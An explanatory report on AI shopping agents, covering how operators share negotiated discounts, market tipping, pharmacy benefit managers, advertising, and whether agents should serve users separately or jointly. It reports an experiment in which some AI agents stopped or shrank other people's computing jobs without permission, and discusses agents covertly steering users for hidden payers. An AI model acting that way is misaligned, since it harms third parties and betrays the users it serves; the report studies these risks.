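|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the whole discount | $170 | $0 | 100% |
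| Takes a $12 commission | $182 | $12 | 60% |
| Sells the top recommendation for $30 an order | $200 | $30 | 0% |

Steering can cost users money without changing the price. If the operator recommends a machine worth $25 less to the user because its maker pays more, the user may pay $170 and believe they got the full discount when they are only $5 better off than before. An operator with its own store could also send the order there and keep the retailer's profit. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026), an opinion piece, lists 29 Google products, including Shopping, Flights and Hotels, alongside the company's assistant.

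Part of what an operator keeps covers its costs. The Autorité de la concurrence cites an estimate that a complex task costs an agent's operator an average of $1.20 in 2026. Most users have the free version, so the operator has to cover this cost with money from elsewhere.

How an operator's commission is calculated affects how hard it bargains. With a commission of 5% of the price, it earns $10 on a $200 vacuum cleaner and $8.50 on a $170 one, so it loses $1.50 by getting its user a $30 discount. If it instead took 20% of whatever it saves the user, it would earn $6 from that discount. But it would then also gain if the manufacturer raised the list price to $250 and still sold at $170. The nominal saving would be $80 and the operator's share $16, so the user would pay $10 more in total for the same machine.

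### Noticing bad service and leaving

An operator gains from keeping more of a discount if

extra kept on an order > chance that the user notices × chance that a user who notices leaves × future profit from that user

Suppose the operator expects to earn $60 from a user in the future and could keep another $10 today. If half of users would notice and half of those would leave, it expects to lose $15, so it passes the $10 on to the user. If only a tenth would notice, it expects to lose $3 and keeps the money. The expected loss is also $3 if half would notice but only a tenth of those would leave, perhaps because another agent wouldn't know their preferences. The operator therefore passes the money on only if enough users would both notice and leave.

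Buyers can easily check whether another store sells the same vacuum cleaner for less, but it's much harder for them to find out that a different model would have suited them better. An operator that wants to avoid complaints therefore has reason to steer users toward less suitable products rather than overcharge them. In Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, people with the weaker agent got worse prices and mostly didn't notice.

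Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, advertisers and others whose interests an agent may serve without its user's knowledge. They expect people with technical skills to protect themselves by customizing their agents, which leaves everyone else more exposed. Good service can also increase the danger, because users stop checking what an agent does once they come to trust it.

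Automatic reordering could make one biased choice last for years. The Autorité de la concurrence warns that if a payment influenced the first purchase, the agent may keep buying the same product without comparing alternatives. A manufacturer might then pay far more than $30 to be the first dishwasher detergent that an agent orders for a new household.

Users may not lose overall even when pass-through is low, because operators that compete for them may spend their commissions on a better free service. In that case, people who buy a lot through the agent subsidize those who mostly use it to write emails.

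### Will one agent take over?

Agranat and Gal argue that the largest agent will tend to grow until its users have few alternatives. More users give an agent more bargaining power, which gets its users better terms, and those terms attract more users. People who are new to agents choose the one that already has the most users, while users of smaller agents switch to it. Network science calls this preferential attachment, and it tends to produce a few very large hubs. Their argument is theoretical, and the article doesn't measure whether larger agents get better prices.

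The earlier example with rising production costs, in which larger groups got lower prices, shows when such a loop could start. Suppose its ten shoppers are divided between agents A and B, which both pass on their whole discount:

| Users of A and B | Price with B | Price with A after one more user joins | Saving from switching to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | $14.00 | $13.75 | $0.25 |
| 6 and 4 | $14.25 | $13.50 | $0.75 |
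| 7 and 3 | $14.50 | $13.25 | $1.25 |
| 9 and 1 | $15.00 | $12.75 | $2.25 |

If B's users think its advice is worth $1 more per order, they stay with B when the split is 6 to 4. At 7 to 3, they start to leave, and each departure gives the rest more reason to follow. This is tipping, in which an early lead grows until one firm dominates.

Once A has all ten users, anyone who leaves bargains alone and pays $15. A's operator can therefore keep up to $2.25 an order before a user who likes both agents equally would leave. If it keeps the full $2.25, each user pays $15, the same as without pooling. Agranat and Gal also warn of this danger and say the benefits of buyer power should go mainly to buyers.

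The loop doesn't start if size brings no discount, as when every unit costs the same to make. A small agent that can credibly switch brands may then get lower prices than a large one that can't, just as hospitals got lower prices than pharmacy chains. Even where size does bring discounts, no seller can keep selling below cost, so the gains from adding users eventually run out.

#### Flashlights and tomatoes

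Agranat and Gal's most original point is that an agent can combine purchases of unrelated products. An agent that represents 20% of flashlight buyers, 15% of tomato buyers and 10% of mug buyers has a small share of each market. But a retailer like Target sells all three, so the agent could threaten to take all of those orders elsewhere.

How much leverage this adds depends on what the retailer would lose. Suppose it makes a profit of $5 on a user's flashlight, $1 on their tomatoes and $3 on their mug. Losing all three sales costs it $9, the same as losing them one at a time, so combining the threats adds nothing. But if the user would also have added other things to the order, worth $4 in profit, the retailer loses $13, and the extra leverage comes from that additional $4 loss.

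This kind of leverage works only against sellers with a wide range of products. A company that makes only flashlights has no sales of other products to lose. General retailers do, but they can also most easily refuse an agent or offer their own, and Amazon has done both.

#### Using several agents

Multi-homing, or using several agents at once, makes tipping less likely. The Autorité de la concurrence found that people and businesses often use more than one agent, partly because the basic versions are free and some agents specialize. A shopper can ask two agents for a price and take the lower offer without abandoning either agent. The smaller agent can win that order, and the larger one can't keep much of a discount without losing the order.

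The freedom to compare agents helps users get a bigger share of the discount an operator negotiates, but it may also make the discount smaller. It weakens pooled bargaining, because an operator can't promise a manufacturer orders that its users may place through another agent.

The market could still tip for reasons unrelated to negotiated prices. The French authority describes a loop in advertising, in which more users attract more advertisers, whose money pays for a better or cheaper service that attracts more users. Users also find it harder to leave an agent as it learns their habits and gains access to their email, calendar and files.

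Ownership of other popular products may matter more than either loop. Muse overtook ChatGPT in Forter's count of agent orders within about ten weeks, so an early lead in users does not always last. But Meta can offer Muse to people who already use its other products. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to competing AI assistants while it investigated.

### Pharmacy benefit managers

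A pharmacy benefit manager (PBM) negotiates drug prices for an employer or insurer and manages the health plan's list of covered drugs. Manufacturers pay rebates to get a good place on the list. By managing the list, a PBM can move patients to a competing drug, which ordinary pharmacies can't do. The three largest PBMs, Caremark, Express Scripts and Optum Rx, have about 80% of the US market, according to Wilson Sonsini's *“Landmark” Settlement in PBM Case Poised to Broadly Reshape Prescription Drug Market*.

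In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission sued all three PBMs over insulin. The FTC alleged that they made manufacturers compete by offering bigger rebates off the list price instead of a lower price after rebates. The PBMs could keep some or all of the rebates and charged manufacturers fees based on the list price. Many patients paid a percentage of the list price, so they paid more as it rose.

An example with invented numbers shows why an employer might not object. A health plan can cover either of two equally good drugs. The patient pays 20% of the list price, and the PBM keeps 10% of any rebate:

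| | Drug with a high list price | Drug with a low list price |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $300 | $80 |
| Rebate | $200 | $0 |
| Patient pays | $60 | $16 |
| Employer pays, after its share of the rebate | $60 | $64 |
| PBM keeps | $20 | $0 |
| Manufacturer keeps | $100 | $80 |

The expensive drug costs the patient and the employer a total of $120, compared with $80 for the cheap one. But choosing the expensive drug saves the employer $4 and earns the PBM $20, so only the patient loses. High pass-through helps only the party that receives it. If the whole rebate went to the employer, the employer would pay just $40 for the expensive drug and have even more reason to choose it. If the patient instead paid 20% of the price after the rebate, and the PBM kept nothing, the cheap drug would cost both the patient and the employer less.

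#### What PBMs keep

PBMs and their critics disagree about how much the PBMs keep, partly because they count different things. According to *Inside PBM Reform*, published by the PBMs' trade association, PCMA, nearly 100% of rebates reach employers. The US Government Accountability Office similarly reported in 2019 that PBMs had kept less than 1% of rebates for Medicare drug plans in 2016.

But a PBM can pass on every rebate and still earn fees from the same negotiation. It can also own pharmacies and send patients to them. In January 2025, FTC staff reported that pharmacies affiliated with the three large PBMs took in more than $7.3 billion above the estimated cost of specialty generic drugs between 2017 and 2022. A shopping agent's operator could likewise pass on every discount while earning money from listing fees or its own store.

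#### The reforms of 2026

Congress responded with a law, signed on February 3, 2026, that requires PBMs to pass on all "rebates, fees, alternative discounts, and other remuneration" to their clients, according to Groom Law Group's *Drug Pricing and Plan Contracting Practices Under Scrutiny*. Pharmacy Times (2026) writes that employers will also get reports twice a year on rebates and net spending. These must include "spread pricing", in which a PBM charges a plan more for a drug than it pays the pharmacy, and explain any benefits that push patients toward a PBM's own pharmacies. The changes begin in 2028 and 2029, according to Mintz's *Congress Passes Landmark PBM Reform in 2026 Spending Bill* (2026), so there are no results yet.

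The FTC settled with Express Scripts the day after the President signed the law. *Cigna Settles FTC Insulin Case, Commits to Drug Pricing Overhaul* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the agreement lasts ten years, with a monitor for the first three, and restricts rebate payments based on list prices. The FTC estimates that the agreement could save patients up to $7 billion. Caremark settled on similar terms on July 14. The FTC expects that settlement to save consumers up to $8.5 billion over ten years, plus up to $4.5 billion from rebates applied at the pharmacy counter. Caremark must offer health plans an option in which patients pay no more than the plan's own price after rebates, which would remove the conflict in the example. *UnitedHealth, FTC reach proposed settlement in insulin case* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Optum Rx reached a tentative settlement in June.

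The savings figures are the regulator's own estimates, and all are upper limits. NCPA's *Democrats attack FTC settlements with PBMs* (2026), from a pharmacists' trade group, reports that congressional Democrats complained in October that the agreements with Express Scripts and Caremark included no fines, repayment of past profits or admission of wrongdoing. American Economic Liberties Project's *FTC’s Settlement With CVS Caremark is Another Win For Big Medicine* (2026) objects that Caremark still belongs to the same company as a major insurer. Such a PBM can find other ways to profit from its recommendations, even if it no longer keeps any rebates.

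For Medicare, the law separates PBMs' pay from drug prices. PCMA, whose members have money at stake, objects that PBMs can then no longer earn more by negotiating harder. Similarly, a shopping agent paid $5 per order regardless of price has no reason to steer its user toward expensive products, but it also has no direct reason to negotiate another $10 off. Its incentive to do so would have to come from the need to keep its users.

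The comparison between pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs) and shopping agents isn't exact. The employers that hire PBMs are large clients with lawyers and consultants, and Congress still decided that they needed more information. Someone buying a vacuum cleaner has no such help, but they can look up its price in a minute, while a PBM's rebates are secret.

### Platforms that already direct demand

Amazon chooses which products shoppers see and also sells its own brands. In 2023 the economists Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay reported that, in searches by people who had installed the study's browser extension, Amazon ranked its own brands higher than similar products from other companies. The advantage was 30% to 60% of what sellers got by paying for a sponsored position.

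This doesn't show that shoppers were worse off. An Amazon-brand phone cable near the top of the page may be as good as its rivals and cheaper. The researchers could compare products only on the features they could observe. Amazon's purchase button, described earlier, lowered prices by rewarding cheap offers. A platform can favor its own products and still help buyers overall, so its critics need to show what buyers would have chosen and paid without the favoritism.

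#### Contracts that forbid lower prices elsewhere

A price-parity clause stops a seller from charging less on its own website or through a rival platform. Suppose a hotel needs to earn $85 for a room, and a booking site takes 15% of the price. Without a clause, the hotel can charge $100 on the site and $85 to guests who book directly. If the clause requires one price everywhere and half of the guests use the site, the hotel has to charge about $92 to average $85 a room. Guests who book directly then pay $7 more.

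The greater danger is that the clause lets the site raise its commission without losing guests. At a 25% commission, a hotel that is free to set its prices will charge $113 on the site, so guests have good reason to book directly. With the clause, everyone pays about $97 and nobody can save money by booking elsewhere. An agent's operator could use such a clause to keep more of the gains, because its users would never find the product cheaper elsewhere.

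Evidence from real clauses is mixed. Matthias Hunold and colleagues studied hotel prices after Germany banned Booking.com's clause. Hotels' own websites then had the lowest price more often, which suggests that the clause had stopped some hotels from offering discounts.

Britain's competition authority fined the comparison site ComparetheMarket £17.9 million in 2020 for contract clauses that stopped home insurers from charging less on rival comparison sites. An appeal tribunal overturned the decision in 2022, finding that the authority hadn't proved that the clauses harmed competition. Whether such a clause raises prices may depend on how many sellers would cut their prices without it and how many buyers would look for the cheaper offer.

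### Advertising in agents

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, the tests covered adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans, while more expensive plans had no ads. Advertisers first paid $60 for every thousand times an ad appeared, but by April the price had fallen to $25. They could also pay $3 to $5 per click.

At those prices, the manufacturer in the vacuum cleaner example could spend the whole discount on advertising. If one click in ten leads to a sale, it pays $30 to $50 per customer. It may prefer that to cutting its price by $30, especially if the ads also reach people who aren't using the agent to shop.

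OpenAI says ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers because a separate system displays them. Another operator told the French authority that it was technically impossible for its ads to influence answers. The authority received no such assurance about commercial partnerships. An agent whose answers aren't influenced by ads could still favor a store that had signed a deal with its operator.

Researchers could test the claim by sending the same shopping requests to accounts with and without ads and comparing the recommendations. Both accounts would need to use the same model, since free and paid plans may use different ones.

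Ads can also influence a shopper without changing the agent's answer. In a format still being tested in July, clicking an ad starts a conversation with the advertiser. The authority worries that people will mistake this for more advice from the agent. European law requires platforms to identify ads clearly and to tell users who paid for them and why they are seeing them. But a label may be easier to miss in the middle of a conversation than beside a list of search results.

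Other operators had made different choices by July. Perplexity had dropped its ad tests because it feared losing users' trust, Anthropic had said it wanted to keep Claude free of ads, and Google did not show ads in Gemini. Users who dislike ads can therefore switch to an agent without them, if they know which agents show ads. These policies could change, especially as complex tasks make agents more expensive to run.

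#### Choosing which offers appear

An operator can make money from its position without ads. Agents usually show only a few offers, so a store left out may get no orders. Online retailers told the French authority that they didn't understand how agents chose, and one wanted a way to challenge its ranking. Some feared that small stores would disappear from view because they couldn't afford deals with operators. One operator replied that agents help small stores because they match products to what a user asks for and don't simply favor the biggest names.

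Both could be right about different agents. The authority sees a risk that operators will favor their own services or their partners', for example by refusing to distribute competing apps, but it doesn't report a case of a shopping agent doing this. A user who gets three good suggestions can't see a fourth, possibly better one that the agent left out because it earned the operator nothing.

### Portability, open standards and disclosure

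Portability lets users take their preferences and history to another agent. In March 2026 Anthropic promoted a tool that supplies a prompt for users to give their old agent, whose answer they then copy into Claude. Google added a similar feature to Gemini. Such tools could raise the share of dissatisfied users who leave above the one-tenth in the example, and make it too risky for the operator to keep the extra $10.

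The Autorité de la concurrence notes that the old agent's operator could block the export by changing the agent's instructions, and that the tools help people who switch completely but not those who want to use two agents side by side. Portability also doesn't transfer bargaining power, because a user who leaves a large agent for a small one can bring their shoe size and favorite brands but not the other 9,999 orders.

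Open standards help new agents reach stores. Without them, a store has to build a separate connection for each agent, and it may decide that a small operator isn't worth the work. The authority recommends open, collaborative control of these standards, because a dominant company that controlled one could set the terms on which everyone else sells. But a store that uses a shared standard can still refuse an agent, or offer a small one a different price from a large one. For now, most agents in Forter's count buy through stores' ordinary web pages anyway.

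Disclosure makes bad service easier to notice. In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher propose standard labels, checked by outside auditors, that show which sources an agent consults, how it weighs them and whether it favors affiliated sellers. Experience with pharmacy benefit managers suggests the labels should cover every kind of payment, because an operator that must disclose only commissions can call them something else.

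A shopper learns very little from a general statement such as "we may receive payments from sellers." It would be more useful to know that the maker of a vacuum cleaner paid the operator $12 for the order and that a similar model, whose maker paid nothing, costs $9 less. Most people won't read even that much for a small purchase such as toothpaste, but a competing agent could read it for them, so disclosure is more useful in a standard format that software can process.

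Agranat and Gal go further and suggest preventing any single agent from combining too much purchasing power. This might also reduce the discount. In the example with ten shoppers, two agents with five users each get a worse price than a single agent would. But neither can keep any of the discount, because its users could get a better price from the other. The shoppers are better off with one large agent only if it passes on more than about 44% of the discount it gets.

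## Should the agent serve each user separately or all its users together?

An AI agent should normally get each user the best result it can. It should ask a user to give something up for the others only if that user has agreed to this and gets a fair share of the gain. However, serving each user separately can leave them all worse off than a joint plan would.

### A shop that gets crowded

An agent can aim for the best result for each user, given what everyone else does, or for the best total for all its users. The two aims usually lead to the same purchases, because when one user buys a vacuum cleaner, the factory can make another for the next user. They conflict when one user's choice leaves other users worse off.

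Suppose 100 users can go to shop A or shop B. A visit to A is worth $10 minus 10 cents for every customer there, because the lines get longer. A visit to B is always worth $2. An agent that serves each user separately keeps sending people to A until A is no better than B, which happens at 80 customers. Everyone then gets $2, the same as they would get if shop A didn't exist.

| Who plans | Customers at A | Value of a visit to A | Value of a visit to B | Total for all 100 users |
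|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent serves each user separately | 80 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $200 |
| Two rival agents each plan for their own 50 users | 54 | $4.60 | $2.00 | $340 |
| One agent plans for all 100 users | 40 | $6.00 | $2.00 | $360 |

An agent that plans for everyone stops sending customers to A after the 40th. The 41st customer would gain $3.90 by choosing A over B, but the longer line would cost the 40 people already there 10 cents each, or $4 in total.

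Nobody does worse under the joint plan than they did before. But the agent keeps 60 users at B even though each of them would rather be at A, where they would get $5.90.

Users also have a reason to leave such an agent. If 50 of the 100 people shop on their own, they all go to A, and the agent does best for its remaining 50 users by sending only 15 of them there. The independent shoppers get $3.50 each, while the agent's users get $2.45 on average. People had the same advantage over agents in the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues.

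Something similar may be happening in the job market. AI has made it easy to apply for a job, so it makes sense for each applicant to apply for more. Shahidi and colleagues cite reports that many firms now get several times as many applications as in previous years, which makes it harder for employers to find the right person.

### Sharing the gain

The simplest way to make the joint plan fair is for users to take turns going to A. If each user goes to A on two trips out of five, everyone averages $3.60 a trip. The agent has to keep a record of who has gone, because if it drew 40 names at random each time, about five users in 100 would get to A no more than once in ten trips. Taking turns doesn't help someone who shops only once.

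The agent could instead charge $4 for a visit to A and divide the money equally among all 100 users. With 40 people at A, the fees bring in $160, or $1.60 for each user. Someone who goes to A gets $6 − $4 + $1.60 = $3.60, and someone who goes to B gets $2 + $1.60 = $3.60, so nobody wants to switch. With the right fee, the agent can serve each user separately, letting them choose freely, and still produce the best total.

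A fee also saves the agent from guessing who cares most about going to A. But $4 matters less to a rich user than to a poor one, so the people who pay it aren't always the ones who would enjoy A the most.

### Holding users to a boycott

Now suppose the 100 users regularly buy the same printer ink. Waiting a month costs each of them $1 in inconvenience, and every user who waits lowers the later price by 2 cents for everyone. If all 100 wait, each saves $2 and ends up $1 better off. The table shows what one user gains or loses:

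| | The other 99 wait | The other 99 buy now |
|---|---|---|
| This user waits | +$1.00 | −$0.98 |
| This user buys now | +$1.98 | $0 |

Buying now leaves this user 98 cents better off whatever the others do. An agent that serves each user separately will therefore never start a boycott, and everyone misses out on the dollar.

The agent has no good reason to impose a boycott on a user who only asked for ink. It has a much better reason to enforce the boycott if the user agreed to join, since other users delayed buying partly because of that promise. Even then, the agent should hold the user to the promise only under certain conditions.

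A boycott needs enough people to take part. If fewer than 50 users wait, each of them loses money, so the agent should collect promises first and call off the boycott if it gets too few. The people who wait also have to benefit from the lower price. Someone who buys a vacuum cleaner once a decade would lose out by waiting, while later buyers got the saving.

The agent should also let users leave a boycott when waiting would cost them more than it saves the group. Each person who waits saves the group $2 (2 cents for each of 100 users), so a user who has to print a thesis tonight and would lose $20 by waiting should be allowed to buy. A fee of about $2 for leaving early, shared among those who wait, would discourage people from leaving for trivial reasons. Even a boycott that every user supports can hurt sellers and other buyers, as described earlier.

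Agents that each serve one user might also organize a boycott without a central planner. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes theoretical work on programs that can read each other's source code before they act. Each agent could follow the rule "wait to buy only if the others' code also tells them to wait." If one agent's code broke this rule, the others would buy too, so even a selfish user would want an agent that follows it. In practice, each agent would need proof that the others were running the code they had shown it.

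### One agent for everyone or one agent each

Experiments suggest that a single agent often serves a group better than separate agents, though much of the advantage seems to come from having all the information in one place. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) created 77 situations in which several people needed something in short supply. They compared one agent that served everyone with teams of agents, one per person, that could message each other.

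The situations closest to shopping involved groups of 4, 8 or 16 people who shared a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip. One person in each group had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honored the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams often failed because the agent that placed the order hadn't seen the request. In at least 94% of completed orders, someone had sent that agent the request, but it had seen the message in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers reran the failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. This fixed 73% of the failures with Claude Opus 5, compared with 46% when they reran them without this block.

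In another test, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible total. With Opus 5, the single agent scored 64%, the teams 30%, and teams that couldn't communicate 7%. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

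Separate agents did much better when they all had the same instructions. In a simulated clinic with no free appointments, each urgent patient's agent had to get a routine patient moved to another time. Teams of separate Opus 5 agents succeeded 70.5% of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers and book before ending the call, the teams' success rate rose to 95.3%. A single agent acting for all the patients, without those instructions, succeeded 84.3% of the time.

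A high total can also hide bad treatment of individuals. In the computing test, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same situation. A researcher whose job was stopped would probably prefer Opus 5, even if the group got less done.

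### Who gets the last one?

An agent with many users needs a rule for cases where two of them want the same thing. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the agent's task as choosing the action with the largest weighted total:

weight of user 1 × value to user 1 + weight of user 2 × value to user 2 + …

The agent must also respect limits, such as keeping each user's private information from the others. The formula doesn't set the weights, so someone has to choose them.

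Yang and colleagues say that without an explicit rule, a model may favor whoever writes most forcefully. A user who demands a restaurant table might then get it ahead of one who asks politely. The researchers tested 26 models on workplace tasks, and nearly all followed instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, for example, fell from 94.2% to 86.8%.

These tests told the models whose instructions mattered more, such as a chief executive's over an engineer's. Customers of a shopping agent have no such ranking. Even if the agent gives them all equal weight, it still has to compare how much each would gain. Comparing what they are willing to pay favors the rich, and asking how badly they need the table gives them a reason to exaggerate.

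*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) develops ways to maximize a group's total benefit while limiting the harm to any person or subgroup. A shopping agent could similarly maximize its users' total savings, as long as nobody does worse than they would have alone. This rule protects people from serious losses, but a plan that follows it can still be unfair. In the example with two shops, the agent could send the same 40 people to A every time.

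Discounts are easier to share among users than restaurant tables. Suppose a manufacturer takes $30 off 100 vacuum cleaners, and 400 users want one. If the agent serves whoever asks first, the discount goes to people who happen to be awake at the right time. A lottery gives everyone the same chance, but 300 people still pay full price. The agent could also average the price, so that each of the 400 users saves $7.50.

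A restaurant table can't be split this way, but users may want different restaurants. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that AI could make a method called deferred acceptance practical for more markets. Each user's agent ranks the restaurants and requests a table at the top one. A restaurant with too many requests keeps those with the highest priority, which a lottery could set, and rejects the rest. The rejected agents try their next choice, and a restaurant can replace an earlier request with a higher-priority one. This continues until no agent has another request to make. A user can't get a better table by lying about their preferences, so an agent can report them honestly and still be loyal to its user.

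Someone also has to try products that nobody has reviewed yet. If the manufacturer won't compensate the 20 testers in the earlier example, the agent could ask for volunteers and pay them $5 each, which is more than their average loss of $4. This would cost its 10,000 users one cent each. Even an agent that cared only about the volunteer could honestly recommend the offer to anyone willing to take the risk.

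### When the buyer and the seller use the same agent

Maximizing its users' total gain doesn't help the agent much when the buyer and the seller are both users. Suppose one user wants to sell a watch for at least $150 and another would pay up to $250. The sale creates a total gain of $100 at any price between those two, so maximizing the total requires the sale but doesn't determine the price, which is what the two users disagree about.

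A single agent that knew both limits could set the price at $200 and save both users the haggling. But they would have to trust the operator to split the gain fairly, and Uber shows why they might not. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) describes a University of Oxford study of 258 British drivers. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, passengers paid more per trip, while drivers' hourly earnings, adjusted for inflation, fell from over £22 to just over £19. Uber's share of fares rose from about 25% to 29%. Uber said it did not recognize these figures. The company can see both what the passenger pays and what the driver earns, while the passenger sees only the fare and the driver only the earnings.

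The operator could instead give each side its own copy of the agent, with a separate memory. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that a loyal agent must keep its user's secrets, resist pressure and refuse requests that its user hasn't authorized. Two copies of the same model could each do this for a different person, as in Anthropic's market for employees' belongings.

But loyal agents can also bargain too hard. Hadfield and Koh describe a "preference selection game," in which people first choose what their agents will want and the agents then bargain. It can pay to send an agent that is less eager for a deal than you are. Suppose two reasonable agents split the watch's $100 gain equally, while a stubborn agent gets $70 from a reasonable one. Two stubborn agents split the gain equally but reach a deal only 70% of the time:

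| Buyer's average gain | Seller's agent is reasonable | Seller's agent is stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent is reasonable | $50 | $30 |
| Buyer's agent is stubborn | $70 | $35 |

The buyer and the seller each do better with a stubborn agent, whatever the other chooses. But if both choose stubborn agents, each gets $35 instead of $50, because failed deals destroy $30 of the gain.

Hadfield and Koh raise this "race to the bottom" as a possibility but don't estimate how likely it is. Telling agents to negotiate aggressively made little difference in Anthropic's experiment, so people may have trouble making their agents stubborn enough to cause the problem. An operator that serves both sides could prevent it by giving everyone a reasonable agent, but this might stop working if a competitor offered a stubborn one.

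### Loyalty to one person

The strictest answer is that an agent should work only for its own user. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) call such systems "agent advocates" in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. These agents would run on the user's own device or in a private, encrypted part of the cloud, where the user could see what they did, and no large platform company would control them.

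Kapoor and colleagues mainly want to protect users from the companies that run agents. They compare a good agent to a lawyer, who represents one side, rather than a matchmaker, who goes back and forth between both. An agent that answers only to its user can't quietly sacrifice that user's interests to benefit the operator's business partners or other customers.

Loyalty of this kind doesn't prevent users from cooperating. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that agent advocates could organize collective action that people now find too much trouble. In the ink example, a loyal agent could tell its user about the boycott, explain the likely gain and sign them up. But they acknowledge that agent advocates don't solve collective action problems in general. The boycott fails if each agent can back out whenever that suits its user.

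They also propose independent clearinghouses that would check agents' transactions for fraud, collusion and harm to others. A clearinghouse could perhaps also hold users' promises to wait, and release everyone from them if too few people joined. The agents would still act for their own users, and the clearinghouse would enforce the users' agreements.

### What the law expects when an agent has many clients

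The law has long dealt with human agents who serve many clients. Under the usual American rules, set out in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a reference work, an agent must act loyally for the benefit of the client, or "principal." An agent who represents both sides of a deal must tell each side, disclose facts that would reasonably affect their decisions, and treat both fairly.

Having competing clients isn't a breach of loyalty in itself. In *Kelly v Cooper*, a 1992 case from Bermuda, a real estate agent was selling two neighboring houses for different owners. A buyer agreed to buy one and then made an offer on the other. The agent didn't tell the second owner about the first deal, and the owner argued that he could have held out for more if he had known. The Privy Council sided with the agent on this point, because people who hire a real estate agent know that it also works for other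 sellers and has to keep their secrets.

Users of a shopping agent also know that it has other customers, but they haven't necessarily agreed to wait for a discount or accept a worse restaurant for those customers' sake. It's also unclear whether these rules apply to shopping agents, since software isn't a legal person and an operator may deny any such duty in its terms. Hadfield and Koh expect that AI agents will need new rules on agency and liability.

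Investment advisers provide a closer model, because they often combine several clients' orders for the same stock. In a 1995 letter to the firm SMC Capital, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission accepted this practice on conditions. The adviser had to disclose its policy and write down how it would divide the shares before placing the order. Every client had to pay the average price and a proportional share of the costs. If the adviser could buy only some of the shares, it normally had to divide them in proportion to each client's order.

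European rules allow a firm to combine clients' orders only if doing so is unlikely to disadvantage any client overall. The firm also has to warn clients that combining orders may sometimes disadvantage them on a particular order. A shopping agent could use the same standard. A user might occasionally pay $3 more because the agent ordered from the group's chosen manufacturer, as long as they could expect to save more than that over the year.

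The comparison with an investment adviser works best for products like printer ink and detergent. Shares of a company's stock are identical, so an adviser can treat clients equally by charging them the same price. But two users who pay the same price for a vacuum cleaner may not benefit equally if it works only on hard floors and one of them has thick carpets.

### What AI companies have published

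The published principles of AI companies deal more clearly with harm to other people than with how to choose fairly between two customers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes the goal of preventing serious harm "to users or others." A boycott that costs someone a dollar is probably not serious harm, so this goal doesn't settle whether an agent should serve its users separately or together.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the "Chain of Command," which determines what a model should do when instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. It ranks instructions by the role of whoever gave them, so it can't decide between two shoppers who want the same table, because both are users. The developer of a shopping agent could add a rule to settle this, such as a lottery. OpenAI also writes that it intends to optimize its models' responses for the user's benefit and not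 for revenue.

Anthropic's main document, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell and Carlsmith, is more detailed. It distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should act on from those whose interests Claude should only consider. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break safety codes that protect others. In judging a possible harm, Claude should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects and whether they consented.

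Their rules on honesty matter more for joint planning. If Claude helps with a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short, without implying that a worse answer is the best it can do. In the example with two shops, an agent that followed this rule couldn't send someone to B and call it their best option, but it could tell them that A was crowded and that it was their turn to go to B.

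Courts may also care whose wishes the agent carries out. In August 2026 an American appeals court lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's shopping agent out of Amazon's store. According to Manchon, the court reasoned that the agent acts only when its user tells it to, so the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers. This argument might be harder to make for an agent that delayed purchases on its own initiative to help other users.

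### Pooling with consent

If users can choose whether to join a pool, the agent can keep much of the benefit of joint planning and still respect individual choice. Before someone joined, the agent could tell them, for example, that members had saved an average of $40 over the past year, but that 6% had lost money and members sometimes had to wait a week. Someone might accept those terms for detergent but not for shoes. A line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, because few people would read it.

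A user who can back out of every purchase gives the operator little to bargain with, as collective energy switching showed. The agent could therefore ask users for a commitment that covers one kind of product for a limited time, such as detergent for six months. People who didn't join would still get the best deal the agent could find for them alone, because consent to join wouldn't mean much if the agent gave deliberately bad service to anyone who refused.

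Each approach needs different information and records:

| | Serve each user separately | Plan for all users | Pool users who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent must know | That user's preferences | Everyone's preferences, in a form it can compare | Members' preferences and what they have promised |
| What it must record | The offers it considered | Who gave something up and who gained | The same, plus the terms each member accepted |
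| What users should be able to check | Whether a better offer was available | Whether the agent followed its published rule | Their own gains and losses from joining |

It is hard to know what even one user wants. Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and how long the sale takes, while a buyer cares about many things and may not be able to list them all. An operator would do best to start with products that people find easy to describe, because it can then combine orders without pushing many people into something that doesn't suit them.

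Comparing gains between people is harder still. One practical solution is to give every user the same number of points each month to spend on priority for scarce items. Someone who really wants a restaurant table on their anniversary can save up for it, and a rich user gets no more points than a poor one. Feeding America, a network of food banks, has used artificial money in this way since 2005 to distribute donated food.

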